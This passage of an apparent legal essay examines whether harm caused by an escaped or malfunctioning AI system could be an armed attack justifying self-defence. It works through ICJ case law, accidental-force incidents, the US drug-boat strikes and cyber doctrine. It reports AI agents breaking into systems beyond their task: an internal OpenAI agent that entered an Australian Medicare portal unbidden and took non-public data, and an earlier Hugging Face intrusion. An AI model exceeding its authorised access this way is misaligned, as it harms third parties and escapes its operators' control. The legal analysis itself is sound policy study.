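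None of this permits bombing. Under Article 50, countermeasures may not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force. The Nicaragua judgment was, if anything, stricter, since it allowed only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged acts to take proportionate countermeasures, and the United States was not one of them. The judgment also barred collective armed force in response to acts that fall short of an armed attack, and that bar applies to these breaches too.

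Two other passages of the judgment support the same conclusion, although neither uses the term *erga omnes*. The United States had accused Nicaragua of violating human rights, which many lawyers would consider a concern of all states. The Court replied that force "could not be the appropriate method" of ensuring respect for those rights. The United States had also complained that Nicaragua had broken political promises to the Organization of American States, the regional body to which both belonged. The Court found that these promises were not legally binding, and added that even if they had been, a single member could hardly enforce them by means that the organisation itself could not use.

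The law on aggression gives the best reason to keep the two readings apart. The ban on aggression is the standard example of a duty owed to all states, so a state that invades another wrongs every state. Yet other states may fight on the invaded state's behalf only if it asks them to. If breaching a duty owed to all states made every state a victim of armed attack, no request would be needed, and the Court would have been wrong to look for one from El Salvador.

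So at stage 3 an uninjured State B could demand that State A shut the system down, and could use lawful means to put pressure on State A if it refused. This is useful if State A's government is delaying to protect a profitable company, but much less useful if State A is already trying as hard as it can and can no longer switch the system off.

### Before anyone is hurt

Neither reading helps State B much at stage 1, when the system is still in the data centre. No state can declare that it *has suffered* an armed attack. A state could at most declare that one is coming, and the Court expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, because neither Nicaragua nor the United States had raised the issue.

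States have asked for help against a danger that had not yet arrived. In 1958 Jordan appealed to Britain and the United States over what it called a threat from the United Arab Republic, the short-lived union of Egypt and Syria. Britain relied on the appeal to send troops, while the Soviet Union objected that the threat was imaginary and that the request had come too late to be valid. This precedent supports State B less than it appears to, because the British troops went to Jordan itself, with its government's consent. A state that fears State A's data centre could likewise invite foreign experts to protect its own hospitals and power grids without anyone having to prove an armed attack.

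The duty owed to everyone is not much more useful at this stage, because State A has harmed nobody and building something dangerous is not usually a breach in itself. When the United States complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively, the Court answered that no rule of international law limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. If a state may build up its own arms, it presumably doesn't break international law merely by allowing a company to train an AI system. A state with no safety rules at all for a plainly hazardous industry might be failing in due diligence before anything goes wrong, but that would be harder to prove, and the remedy would still not include force.

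A treaty would change this. If State A had joined an agreement like MIRI's, it would be in breach as soon as it allowed a forbidden training run, even if the run caused no harm. Every other party might count as injured under Article 42, because each gives up superintelligence on the understanding that the rest do too. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it wrote that part of the article. The parties could then suspend their own obligations to State A or take other countermeasures, as long as they used no force. If State A had never joined, it would have broken no promise, and State B could use only diplomacy and whatever other pressure is lawful against a state that has done it no wrong.

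## Gulf mines, the Belgrade embassy and a stray missile: force without intention

In the standing example, nobody at the company in State A wants a hospital to fail. If an armed attack has to be intentional, State B has no claim to self-defence even at stage 3, however many people die. The UN Charter does not mention intention. When the judges in the Nicaragua case declined to classify the border incursions, they cited the lack of evidence about motive (paragraph 231), which suggests that motive matters but leaves open how much. The Court came closer to an answer seventeen years later, in a case about naval mines.

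### Mines in the Persian Gulf

Iran and Iraq were at war from 1980 to 1988, and both laid mines in the Persian Gulf that damaged neutral ships. The US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American forces wrecked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. The United States then attacked two more groups of platforms and destroyed Iranian warships.

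The United States reported both operations to the Security Council as self-defence. Iran sued under the two countries' 1955 treaty of friendship. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American defence. It awarded Iran no compensation, however, because it found that the attacks had not interfered with any trade the treaty protected.

The United States did not claim to be defending other neutral states, which would have required a request from one of them. It therefore had to show that Iran was responsible for attacks on the United States itself, and that those attacks were grave enough to be armed attacks.

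The burden of proof was on the United States, so the Court did not need to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile at the *Sea Isle City*. The American claim failed unless the evidence showed that it was Iran. The judges found the satellite images too unclear, and they could not rely on a Kuwaiti officer who testified ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead. Press and shipping-industry reports blaming Iran added little, since many reports can come from a single source. In the case of the *Roberts*, searchers had found moored mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of mines aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both sides had been laying mines.

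This standard would be hard to meet for a government that wants to act while hospitals are failing. State B would have to prove that the system built in State A was causing the failures, rather than another developer's system, a criminal gang or an ordinary software fault. Statements from forty governments would add little evidence if they all repeated the same intelligence report.

State B's sincere belief would not be enough either. The United States had asked for a "measure of discretion" over steps it took in good faith, but the Court replied that the necessity requirement in self-defence is strict and objective and leaves no room for one. It noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that destroying them had not seemed necessary. State B would have the same difficulty showing necessity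 if it bombed the data centre without ever having complained to State A about it.

### The search for a "specific intention"

In paragraph 64 the judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran had carried out all the attacks that the United States complained of before the first strike on the platforms, but they still found no armed attack on the United States. The missile that hit the *Sea Isle City* had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so whoever fired it could not have aimed at that ship, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. The *Texaco Caribbean*, which had struck a mine, was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. American forces had boarded an Iranian vessel carrying mines, but had no evidence that its crew were laying them against the United States in particular. The United States had also not established that the mine that damaged the tanker *Bridgeton*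 was laid "with the specific intention of harming that ship ...".

Read strictly, this passage means that an attacker must intend to harm the very state that claims self-defence. No AI accident could meet that condition. But the Court may only have been asking whether the United States was the victim at all. Iran was at war with Iraq, and the Gulf was full of other countries' ships. A missile or mine meant for shipping in general isn't obviously an attack on the United States just because an American ship was there. This reading explains why the judges discussed the aim of the weapons together with the flags of the ships. The Court also ends the paragraph by saying that the incidents, even taken together, were not among the gravest forms of force, so the lack of a specific intention may only have made them less grave.

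The Court's treatment of the *Roberts* supports the more modest reading. The United States had told the Security Council that Iran laid mines in lanes it knew American ships used, intending to damage or sink them. In paragraph 72, the Court did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel might justify self-defence. It then rejected the American claim in view of "all the circumstances", but specified only the inconclusive evidence that Iran was responsible. If a specific intention were a firm condition, the Court would probably have applied it here too.

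William Taft, then Legal Adviser to the US State Department, criticised the judgment in a 2004 article, *Self-Defense and the Oil Platforms Decision*. He rejected the idea that a state must show that its attacker intended to harm that state in particular. Taft was defending his own government's conduct, but there is a good argument for his position. A state that mines a busy shipping lane without caring whose ships it sinks is at least as dangerous to neutrals as one that chooses its victims. If self-defence required a specific intention, the careless state would have more protection from a lawful response than the deliberate one.

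A minefield is probably the closest thing in the Court's case law to a danger aimed at nobody in particular. A mine explodes under whichever ship sets it off, perhaps long after it was laid. An escaped AI system could also harm people whom nobody had chosen. But whoever lays a mine generally does so to damage ships or frighten them away. Taft's objection shows at most that attackers aren't excused by indifference to who their victims are, which doesn't make a company that wanted to sell software an attacker.

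### Four mistakes and what followed

In other cases, states have had to decide how to respond to force that someone used by mistake.

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq war, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States said that the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice and, as Buchan recounts, claimed that the Americans had intentionally fired on a civilian airliner. It added that even a mistake would have involved gross negligence and recklessness and been no less unlawful. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

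The crew of the *Vincennes* mistakenly believed they were defending themselves, and State B could likewise misread the evidence and bomb a harmless data centre. In 1988, several governments, including those of Britain and France, seemed to accept that an honest mistake about whether an attack was under way might not be unlawful. That view is hard to reconcile with the strict, objective standard the Court applied to the oil platforms fifteen years later.

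On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office and had used an outdated map. The embassy had moved in 1996, and the CIA had since reviewed the map twice without noticing.

China told the Security Council that the bombing was a gross violation of its sovereignty and a blatant breach of international law, "[w]hether deliberate or not". It did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force, or claim a right to use force itself. China demanded an apology and an investigation, suspended military contacts with the United States, and later accepted compensation for the victims and the building.

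On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan protested the violation of its airspace, raised the matter at the United Nations and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, said that his country could have responded but had shown restraint. In August India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedure.

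On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland summoned the Russian ambassador, raised the readiness of some of its forces and considered asking its NATO allies for formal consultations. NATO's mutual-defence clause applies to an "armed attack", the same term used in Article 51. The next day, President Andrzej Duda said that the missile was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile and that nothing indicated an intentional attack on Poland. Ukraine's president at first denied that the missile was Ukrainian. Poland did not use force or request the consultations.

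Duda's statement is good evidence that governments treat intention as important. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, likewise said there was no sign of a deliberate attack, but he added that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because it had made Ukraine's air defence necessary. This second point is about causation, since no Ukrainian missile would have landed in Poland if Russia had not fired at Ukraine, whatever anyone intended.

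None of the four injured states openly used force in self-defence. This seems to suggest that accidental force is not an armed attack, but the necessity requirement is another explanation. Each incident was over within minutes, usually leaving nothing to defend against. China, for example, could not have protected its embassy by bombing an American airbase a week later. Necessity would therefore probably have ruled out force even if each incident had been an armed attack.

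An ongoing accident would be a better test. Suppose a faulty missile battery in State A fires at a town in State B every hour and its crew cannot shut it down. State B should first ask State A to destroy the battery or agree to its destruction. If State A can do neither in time, it is hard to believe that State B must leave the town under fire just because nobody in State A is hostile. Lawyers might disagree about whether to call State B's response self-defence. The AI system at stage 3 also keeps doing harm, but unlike the battery, it does not belong to State A's army.

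### Three kinds of intent

Some scholars, including Olivier Corten, Christian Henderson and Erin Pobjie, think that even a use of force must be intentional. If they are right, an armed attack must be too. Buchan disagrees with them and distinguishes three possible meanings of "intention".

- With *specific intent*, a state means to use force against a particular target in another state and hits that target.
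- With *hostile intent*, a state means to use force against a particular state, even if it hits the wrong target there.
- With *general intent*, a state means to use force against somebody, and it does not matter where the force lands.

These definitions give different answers for the cases above.

| Incident | Specific intent | Hostile intent towards the injured state | General intent |
|---|---|---|---|
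| A mine meant for Iraq's trade hits an American tanker | No | No | Yes |
| Iran Air 655, on the American account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belgrade embassy, on the American account | No | No | Yes |
| India's missile | No | No | No |
| A Ukrainian air-defence missile lands in Poland | No | No | Arguably, since Ukraine was firing at Russian missiles |
| AI accident at stage 3 | No | No | No |

The writers who have looked at the question closely generally favour requiring hostile intent. Corten argues that using force against a state presupposes an intention to make it do or not do something. Henderson draws on the rule against intervention, which bans coercing other states in matters that are theirs to decide. He regards force as one kind of intervention and finds "unintentional coercion" a strange idea. Pobjie notes that the Charter's ban on force continued, in many ways, a 1928 treaty against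 war as an instrument of national policy, which a state could hardly wage by accident. She also discusses the ban on *threats* of force, which is in the same article of the Charter and requires intention.

Buchan replies that these rules are related but different. The 1928 treaty was about war, whereas Article 2(4) covers any force. The rule against intervention concerns coercion, and the ban on force concerns violence. A threat of force may require an intention that the use of force does not. These replies weaken the argument for intention but don't prove that force can be unintentional, so the answer depends largely on what states have said and done.

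Supporters of a hostile intent requirement cite the Belgrade bombing, because China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking Article 2(4). But China said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy, and Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the UN Charter. Buchan suggests that these states may have thought it was enough that the United States meant to bomb somebody, that using the old map was negligent, or that the United States was responsible simply because its conduct led to the bombing. He prefers the last explanation, because China condemned the bombing whether or not it was deliberate. That is plausible, but the debate took place within a day of the bombing, before anyone knew why it had happened. China may only have meant that it was not yet ready to discuss American excuses.

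The International Court of Justice could have considered mistakes in a later case but did not. Cameroon complained in 1994 that Nigerian troops had occupied the Bakassi peninsula, and Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" that the land was its own, or at least a "reasonable mistake". In its 2002 judgment, the Court gave the peninsula to Cameroon and saw no need to decide whether Nigeria had used unlawful force.

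More recently, governments have published their views on how the law applies to cyber operations. According to Buchan, none has made intention or negligence a condition for a use of force. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the United States lists intent as one factor among several. This is Buchan's best evidence, but these governments were discussing operations that a state launches on purpose, and considering how many of the consequences to count. They could hold this view and still think that a missile accidentally launched during maintenance was not a use of force.

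Those who require hostile intent can still cover some disasters that nobody wants. They accept that such intent can also exist if a state goes ahead with an operation whose violent effects are virtually certain. A government that was virtually sure an AI project would kill people abroad, and carried on anyway, might therefore have the necessary intent. But the companies building AI and their governments presumably do not share MIRI's near-certainty of disaster.

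### Causation instead of intention

Buchan rejects a requirement of negligence or any of the three kinds of intent, partly because it is very hard to prove what a state intended, and partly because the victim needs the same protection whether or not the force was a mistake. Requiring intent would leave gaps in that protection whenever an AI system hit something that nobody had told it to hit.

Causation limits responsibility instead, in two steps. The first is factual: a state is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. This test can find several causes of one event, but it works badly if each would have been enough by itself. If several states separately launch cyber operations against the same military network, and any one of them would have disabled it, each state can say that the network would have gone down without its operation.

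The second step is to decide whether the link between conduct and harm is close enough to justify responsibility. Courts have sometimes required the harm to be a direct result of the conduct, which excludes much of what software does as it spreads. They have also used proximate cause, a term vague enough to leave the answer largely to the judge. Buchan prefers reasonable foreseeability, which depends on what a reasonable state in the same position would have expected when it acted.

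This differs from negligence, since a state that took every reasonable precaution may still be responsible for harm it should have foreseen. He imagines a state that secretly places AI malware in a nuclear plant whose computers have no connection to the internet. A technician accidentally releases it, and it does damage in other countries. The state is responsible even if it tried hard to confine the malware, because anyone could foresee that a hidden virus might escape.

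### One malfunction, worked through

A slightly extended version of one of Buchan's examples shows how the test would apply to an AI malfunction. Suppose State A's intelligence service sends AI software into State B's networks to copy files secretly. The service has not programmed it to attack anything. The software adapts to the networks and begins shutting down machines because this helps it copy files. Some of those machines run a hospital, and patients die.

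State A has probably not used force under any of the three kinds of intent, because it meant only to spy.

1. The deaths are the kind of harm that can make an operation a use of force.
2. The intelligence service is an organ of State A, so its conduct counts as State A's, even if it exceeded its orders.
3. The patients would not have died if State A had not launched the software.
4. The remaining question is whether a reasonable state would have foreseen, at the time of the launch, that the software might do something like this.

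The answer to the last question depends on what State A knew and what it should have known. The harm was foreseeable if earlier versions of the software had shut down machines during testing, or if State A had barely tested it and so had no good reason to be confident about how it would behave. State A's best defence would be that it had tested the software thoroughly, had used it many times without trouble, and had good grounds for confidence. The harm might then count as an unforeseeable accident rather than a use of force by State A.

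When Buchan wrote the article, he did not think AI could yet develop attack capabilities that its developers had not given it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a government would find it harder to say that nobody could have expected an AI system to attack computers that were not part of its task.

Foreseeability is an imprecise test, however. Developers often admit that they cannot predict what their systems will do. If a state need only foresee that *something* might go wrong, almost every failure is foreseeable, and the test comes close to the strict liability that Buchan says would be too broad. If the state must foresee the particular kind of harm, the test excludes novel failures, which worry people most. Buchan leans towards the broad version because he thinks states should not deploy systems whose behaviour they cannot be reasonably confident about.

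Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, reaches a similar conclusion in a March 2026 blog post. He argues that the opacity of AI makes it even less realistic to look for a guilty mind, and that states which deploy AI cyber tools without adequate testing should answer for predictable harm. But he overstates the Nicaragua judgment when he says it bases armed attack on scale and effects rather than intention, since the passage he cites does not mention intention.

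### Armed attack without a state of mind

An armed attack might have to be intentional even if a use of force need not be. Katie Johnston argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Armed Attack" Threshold in International Law* (International Law Studies, 2026) that the definition of armed attack has no subjective element, such as fault or intention. In her view, how or why a state decided to use force is irrelevant under the law on resorting to force. The armed attack threshold is therefore the same whether a human or a machine made the decision, and whether or not the decision was mistaken.

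Her view has some support in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations. Buchan reports that the manual counts all reasonably foreseeable effects of a cyber operation when deciding whether it is an armed attack. Johnston's view also fits the case of the faulty missile battery. People under fire usually cannot find out what the other side intends, and if they had to know before they could defend themselves, it would often be too late.

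Johnston's view keeps the requirement of necessity, which limits the risk that states would go to war over accidents. If India's missile had carried a warhead and killed thousands of people, Pakistan could have called the accident an armed attack and fired back. But if India had immediately admitted the error and shown that no more missiles were coming, Pakistan would have had nothing to defend itself against. Intention therefore still matters as evidence of whether the danger will continue. India's two days of silence were dangerous because Pakistan could only guess whether another missile would follow.

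The phrase "specific intention" in the *Oil Platforms* judgment and the statements about Przewodów remain difficulties for Johnston's view, but neither is decisive. On the more modest reading of the judgment, the Court was only asking whether anyone had attacked the United States. Its search for an intention would then not make intention a requirement for every armed attack, so this reading is compatible with Johnston's view.

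### What this proves about a private laboratory

Buchan and Johnston both discuss force used by states. Buchan expressly leaves aside whether the customary ban on force binds anyone else. Johnston treats AI as a means of making or informing a decision to use force, and she leaves the question of whose conduct the force is to the general rules of attribution. She does not think the law on force should change its standards to anticipate how those rules may develop.

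So even if both of them are right, State B has answered only the objection that there was no armed attack because nobody intended one. State A can still argue that it did nothing that could be an attack. In each of the mistakes described above, a state's armed forces fired or accidentally launched a weapon, whereas stage 3 involves only a company whose product went wrong.

State B's lawyers might try to fill the gap with causation, arguing that State A could have prevented the deaths by banning the training run, and that the deaths were foreseeable because serious experts had warned of them. But this skips step 2 of the worked example, which asks whether the conduct was State A's before considering causation. The argument also conflicts with the Nicaragua judgment, under which even arming rebels is not an armed attack, although the resulting deaths are entirely foreseeable.

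The position would be different if State A's defence ministry had built the system. Buchan gives the example of an AI system that a state uses only to defend its own networks, but that malfunctions and attacks computers in another state. A system that escaped from a government laboratory would be similar. If the escape was foreseeable and caused the hospitals to fail, Buchan would probably find a use of force, and Johnston could accept that it was an armed attack if the harm was grave enough. The same accident could therefore give State B a right of self-defence if it began in a government laboratory but not if it began in a private one.

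Even a government's escaped system would probably not have used force at stage 2, when it was running on foreign servers but doing no damage. Buchan infers from state practice that merely placing software capable of attack in another state's networks is not a use of force, however large the intrusion. He thinks it may be an unlawful threat of force, but a threat requires intention, so a government that has lost control of its system is not making one.

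## Strikes on alleged drug boats: calling a non-military harm an armed attack

Even if an attack does not have to be intentional, Article 51 requires it to be armed, which presumably excludes some attacks. Craig Martin, a law professor at Washburn University, points out that the debates over drafting Article 2(4) limited "force" to military force. In *Atmospheric Intervention* (2020), he adds that lawyers traditionally took an armed attack to involve a weapon. At stage 3 there are many deaths but no obvious weapon. Since September 2025 the United States has claimed self-defence against a similar harm, the deaths of Americans from smuggled drugs.

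### From overdoses to an armed attack

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the southern Caribbean, reportedly killing 11 people. The government said the boat was carrying drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang it had designated as a terrorist organisation. President Donald Trump relied on the right of self-defence in a letter to Congress, which McBrien published on the website Lawfare.

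After another strike on 15 September, the US government (2025) sent Congress a notice that went further. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Drug cartels "illegally and directly" cause the deaths of tens of thousands of Americans each year.
2. Decades of police work have not stopped them, and they have become better armed, better organised and more violent.
3. The President has therefore determined that they are "non-state armed groups" and that their actions constitute an armed attack on the United States.
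4. Because of the "cumulative effects" of these acts, the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels and must use force in self-defence.

The government gave no exact number of deaths, and did not say how many people had died from drugs that arrived by sea.

The deaths in step 1 and the weapons in step 2 are both real, but the weapons did not cause the deaths, and nobody claims they did. The alleged armed attack in step 3 combines the two. By the same reasoning, a chemical company with armed guards would commit an armed attack if its product poisoned people abroad.

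The word "directly" is also doubtful. Several dealers and a buyer who chose to take the drug usually come between the boat and the death. The government itself described the cargo it destroyed on 15 September as drugs that "could ultimately be used to kill Americans".

A defender of the strikes could answer that a cartel that put the same poison in a city's water would clearly have attacked the city, and that it should not matter if the cartel exploits people's addiction instead. This is a fair objection, especially as some buyers do not know what is in the pills they take. But a dealer wants customers who live to buy again, and the trade works only because people seek the drug out. Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) relies on this difference when it says that the destruction of the World Trade Center in 2001 qualifies as an armed attack,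 while supplying drugs to willing customers clearly does not.

### How states and lawyers answered

The Security Council discussed the strikes on 10 October 2025. In a UN recording, the American diplomat John Kelley tells the Council that the President had directed the operations "consistent with article 51". According to the record of the UN Security Council's *10015th meeting* (2025), Russia, which spoke before him, said that 87 per cent of the cocaine entering the United States comes through the Pacific, where Venezuela has no coast. China urged the United States to return to normal law enforcement. Slovenia also preferred cooperation between police forces and courts, and warned that the events could set a dangerous precedent.

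Russia and China had their own reasons to object to the strikes, but some of America's allies objected too. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law, reports that France's foreign minister said the operations violated international law and that the European Union's foreign policy chief saw no legal justification for them. Several states stopped sharing intelligence for the operations. UN human rights experts rejected the American premise that the cartels were carrying out armed attacks, and so found no right of self-defence under Article 51, according to CounterVortex's *UN experts demand end to US strikes on 'drug boats'*.

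As the case report explains, the claim that drug trafficking is an armed attack fails even on the American view of the law, which treats any use of force as an armed attack. A use of force usually means physical coercion by military means, and no cartel was doing that to the United States. Counting many shipments together does not help, because although small attacks may add up to a grave one, drug sales are not attacks. The same applies to an escaped AI system that closes one clinic in each of forty countries. Even if the law allows governments to add the closures together, each closure must first be an act of force.

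The strikes were also hard to justify as necessary self-defense. Fentanyl, the main cause of American overdose deaths, enters mostly over land from Mexico, while the boats in the Caribbean mostly carried cocaine bound for Europe. The Coast Guard was meanwhile seizing drugs at a record pace without killing the crews. So even if the overdoses had been an armed attack, sinking these boats would have been a poor way to stop it.

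Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that under this reasoning the government could call trafficking by a group of any size an attack and respond with lethal force. One could extend the argument to cigarette exporters, whose product also kills many of its users. Unlike cigarettes, cocaine is illegal, but breaking a drug law does not make a sale an armed attack.

In a classified legal opinion supporting the strikes, the Justice Department reportedly also argues that the United States is acting in collective self-defence of various Latin American countries. The Intercept (2025) notes that some of the strikes may be killing those countries' own citizens. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a country must ask for such help, but the presidents of Mexico and Colombia protested. In September 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to seek the approval of allies in the region but said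 that the United States could still act alone (CBS News, *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*). Approval would not be enough for collective self-defence, since a government can agree to a strike on smugglers without believing that it is under armed attack.

### The claim in late 2026

The US administration still calls the strikes lawful self-defence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), written after a strike on 30 November 2026. The next day, Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) counted at least 249 deaths and 81 destroyed vessels in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites a slightly lower Associated Press figure of 246 deaths.

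Opposition has also continued. In a September statement, *United States*, the UN experts Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026) demanded an end to what they called unlawful killings. Relatives of two Trinidadian men who died in one strike have sued the US government in an American court. So have Ecuadorian fishermen, who say that American drones hit their boat hours after Ecuador's navy had inspected it and found nothing illegal.

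The administration has also told Congress that the strikes do not amount to "hostilities" under the American law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. It is odd for a government to say that it is fighting off an armed attack but is not engaged in hostilities, though "hostilities" is a term of domestic law here and may have its own meaning.

More than a year of strikes is state practice, but most other states that have commented have objected, so the strikes have probably not changed customary law. The claim could still help State B in one situation, if State A were the United States. State B could then quote the notice to Congress back at it, because a private organisation's product would again have killed many foreigners without the use of soldiers. Other governments would have no reason to be persuaded, but the United States would find the argument awkward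 to reject.

### What cyber operations changed

States have also widened the meaning of "armed" to cover computer code, with much less protest. They have applied the principle, from paragraph 39 of the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, that the Charter covers force by any weapon. At a summit in 2014, NATO's members agreed that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke their mutual-defence clause, which requires an armed attack. Marques lists Australia, Estonia, France and the United States among the states that look mainly at a cyber operation's consequences to judge whether it is a use of force.

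The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies a similar test to armed attacks. As Martin describes it, an operation can qualify without explosives or conventional weapons if its consequences, such as deaths or destroyed infrastructure, are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Some of the manual's experts would have included severe economic harm. Under the manual, several small operations could also together make up an armed attack.

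On this approach, an armed attack doesn't require a weapon, but it still requires an operation against somebody. For example, a person or government gets into another country's computers, or overloads them from outside, and makes them fail. The comparison with bombs is meant to separate grave operations from trivial ones, not to turn every grave harm into an operation. An army that sprays a virus over a city has attacked the city, but travellers who bring in the same virus have not, even if they infect more people.

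Lawyers often call the first kind of operation hostile. This label need not bring back the requirement of intention that most of the Tallinn experts rejected, because the test can be whether the operation interfered with other people's bodies or machines without their consent, whatever the people behind it intended. Spying software that shuts down a hospital by mistake would meet this test, but a shipment of cocaine would not, even if the smuggler hates Americans.

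The manual also lists factors that help to show whether a cyber operation is a use of force at all, including how directly and quickly it causes harm and whether it has a military character. Drug smuggling harms people indirectly and slowly, and it has little military character. A cyber operation that cuts the power to an intensive care ward causes direct and immediate harm, whoever carries it out.

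### Climate change as a second test

Martin worries that this distinction will not last. Once an armed attack requires neither a conventional weapon nor an intention to harm, he thinks the term could easily be extended to reckless pollution. He predicts that governments will one day want to use force against "climate rogue states", meaning states whose emissions flagrantly breach their legal obligations. In 2019 *The Economist* had already compared Brazil's deforestation of the Amazon to an act of war.

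He sets out the case for self-defence to warn against it. He says its supporters would have to abandon the requirement of an armed attack and invent a new trigger, because emissions are nothing like an attack, even a distant one. The harm builds up worldwide over many years, and every state contributes to it, including the one claiming to defend itself. Mexico, for example, could hardly prove that oil production from Canada's tar sands had caused any particular threat to Mexican security.

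An AI accident avoids most of these difficulties. At stage 3 the hospitals fail within a short time, investigators might trace the failures to a single system, and State B did not help build it. State B therefore has a stronger case than a state suffering from climate change, at least on causation.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is a closer comparison. Martin imagines that India, suffering from severe heat, announces a large project to cool the atmosphere and goes ahead even though other countries fear it will be disastrous. *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025) discusses one method, spraying particles into the stratosphere, that many states and even some private actors could afford. Almost no international rules deal with it specifically. As with AI, the people in charge may mean well, and one project could endanger everyone.

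Martin suspects that many states would regard the Indian project as a threat to international peace and security that justified collective action, possibly including force. This is the language of Article 39, which lets the Security Council act without an armed attack. A state could therefore accept everything he says about geoengineering and still deny that it gives anyone a right of self-defence.

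The usual objection to relaxing the rules on force is that the extra wars would do more harm than the danger they were meant to prevent. Martin (2020), in *Climate Wars and Jus ad Bellum*, admits that this objection is weaker if the danger is existential, a concession MIRI's drafters would welcome. He would keep the rules anyway, because governments would use a new right to use force as a pretext and would probably use it against weak states. Both worries apply to AI. A government that had fallen behind in the AI race could call its rival's data centre a danger to humanity, and would be much more willing to bomb it if the rival had no nuclear weapons.

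### Whether the software at stage 3 is a weapon

The standing example does not say *how* the system disables the hospitals, and the answer may depend on this.

Suppose first that the hospitals had bought the company's software and it failed. This happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals in several countries. It was a commercial accident, and a worse one would still be a matter for compensation. The hospitals had agreed to install the product, although they had not agreed to the failure.

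Now suppose the escaped system breaks into hospitals that never dealt with the company and shuts down their machines. This looks much more like WannaCry, the malware that disrupted many English hospitals in 2017. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but neither publicly treated it as an armed attack. However, WannaCry caused no confirmed deaths, and an intrusion that killed patients in forty countries would be much more likely to meet the test of scale and effects.

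State B's lawyers could argue that such software is a weapon regardless of who launched it. Most governments would call the same code a weapon if a foreign army had sent it, and a ventilator failure harms a patient just as much when the code comes from a company. The lawyers could add that it doesn't matter that the company meant to build a useful product, since the hijackers of September 2001 used civilian airliners and few people doubt that the attack was armed. On this view, whether an attack is "armed" depends on what hits the victim, and other parts of the law deal with who sent it and why.

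The argument defeats the objection that software made for peaceful purposes can never be a weapon. The best reply is that an airliner that hits a skyscraper in fog may do the same damage as a hijacked one, yet nobody would call that crash an armed attack. The hijackers turned the aircraft into weapons by using them to kill. A civilian object can therefore be a weapon whoever uses it to attack, but it does not follow that it is a weapon when nobody is using it that way. At stage 3, no person or government is using the system against the hospitals.

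State B can answer that an airliner lost in fog hits a building by accident, whereas the system got past passwords and other defences meant to keep intruders out, which a faulty machine does not usually do. This difference is real, but it helps State B only if the system itself can count as the one who used the weapon. Otherwise, the better view is that stage 3 can have effects as grave as those of an armed attack without being "armed" in the sense of Article 51.

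## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system: when a host state answers for an AI

Even if State B convinces everyone that software which breaks into hospitals is a weapon, it must still show who was responsible for the attack. State B wants to bomb a building in State A, so it will naturally claim that State A was the attacker. Whether that claim succeeds depends on the rules of attribution. In 2026 an American company's AI broke into an Australian government system without being told to, and Australia had to decide whom to blame.

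### The break-in

OpenAI had asked one of its internal agents to research public spending on medicine. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as using websites, as well as produce text. This one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

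Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past activity that followed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, and did so through an email address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the office of the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced it on 24 September.

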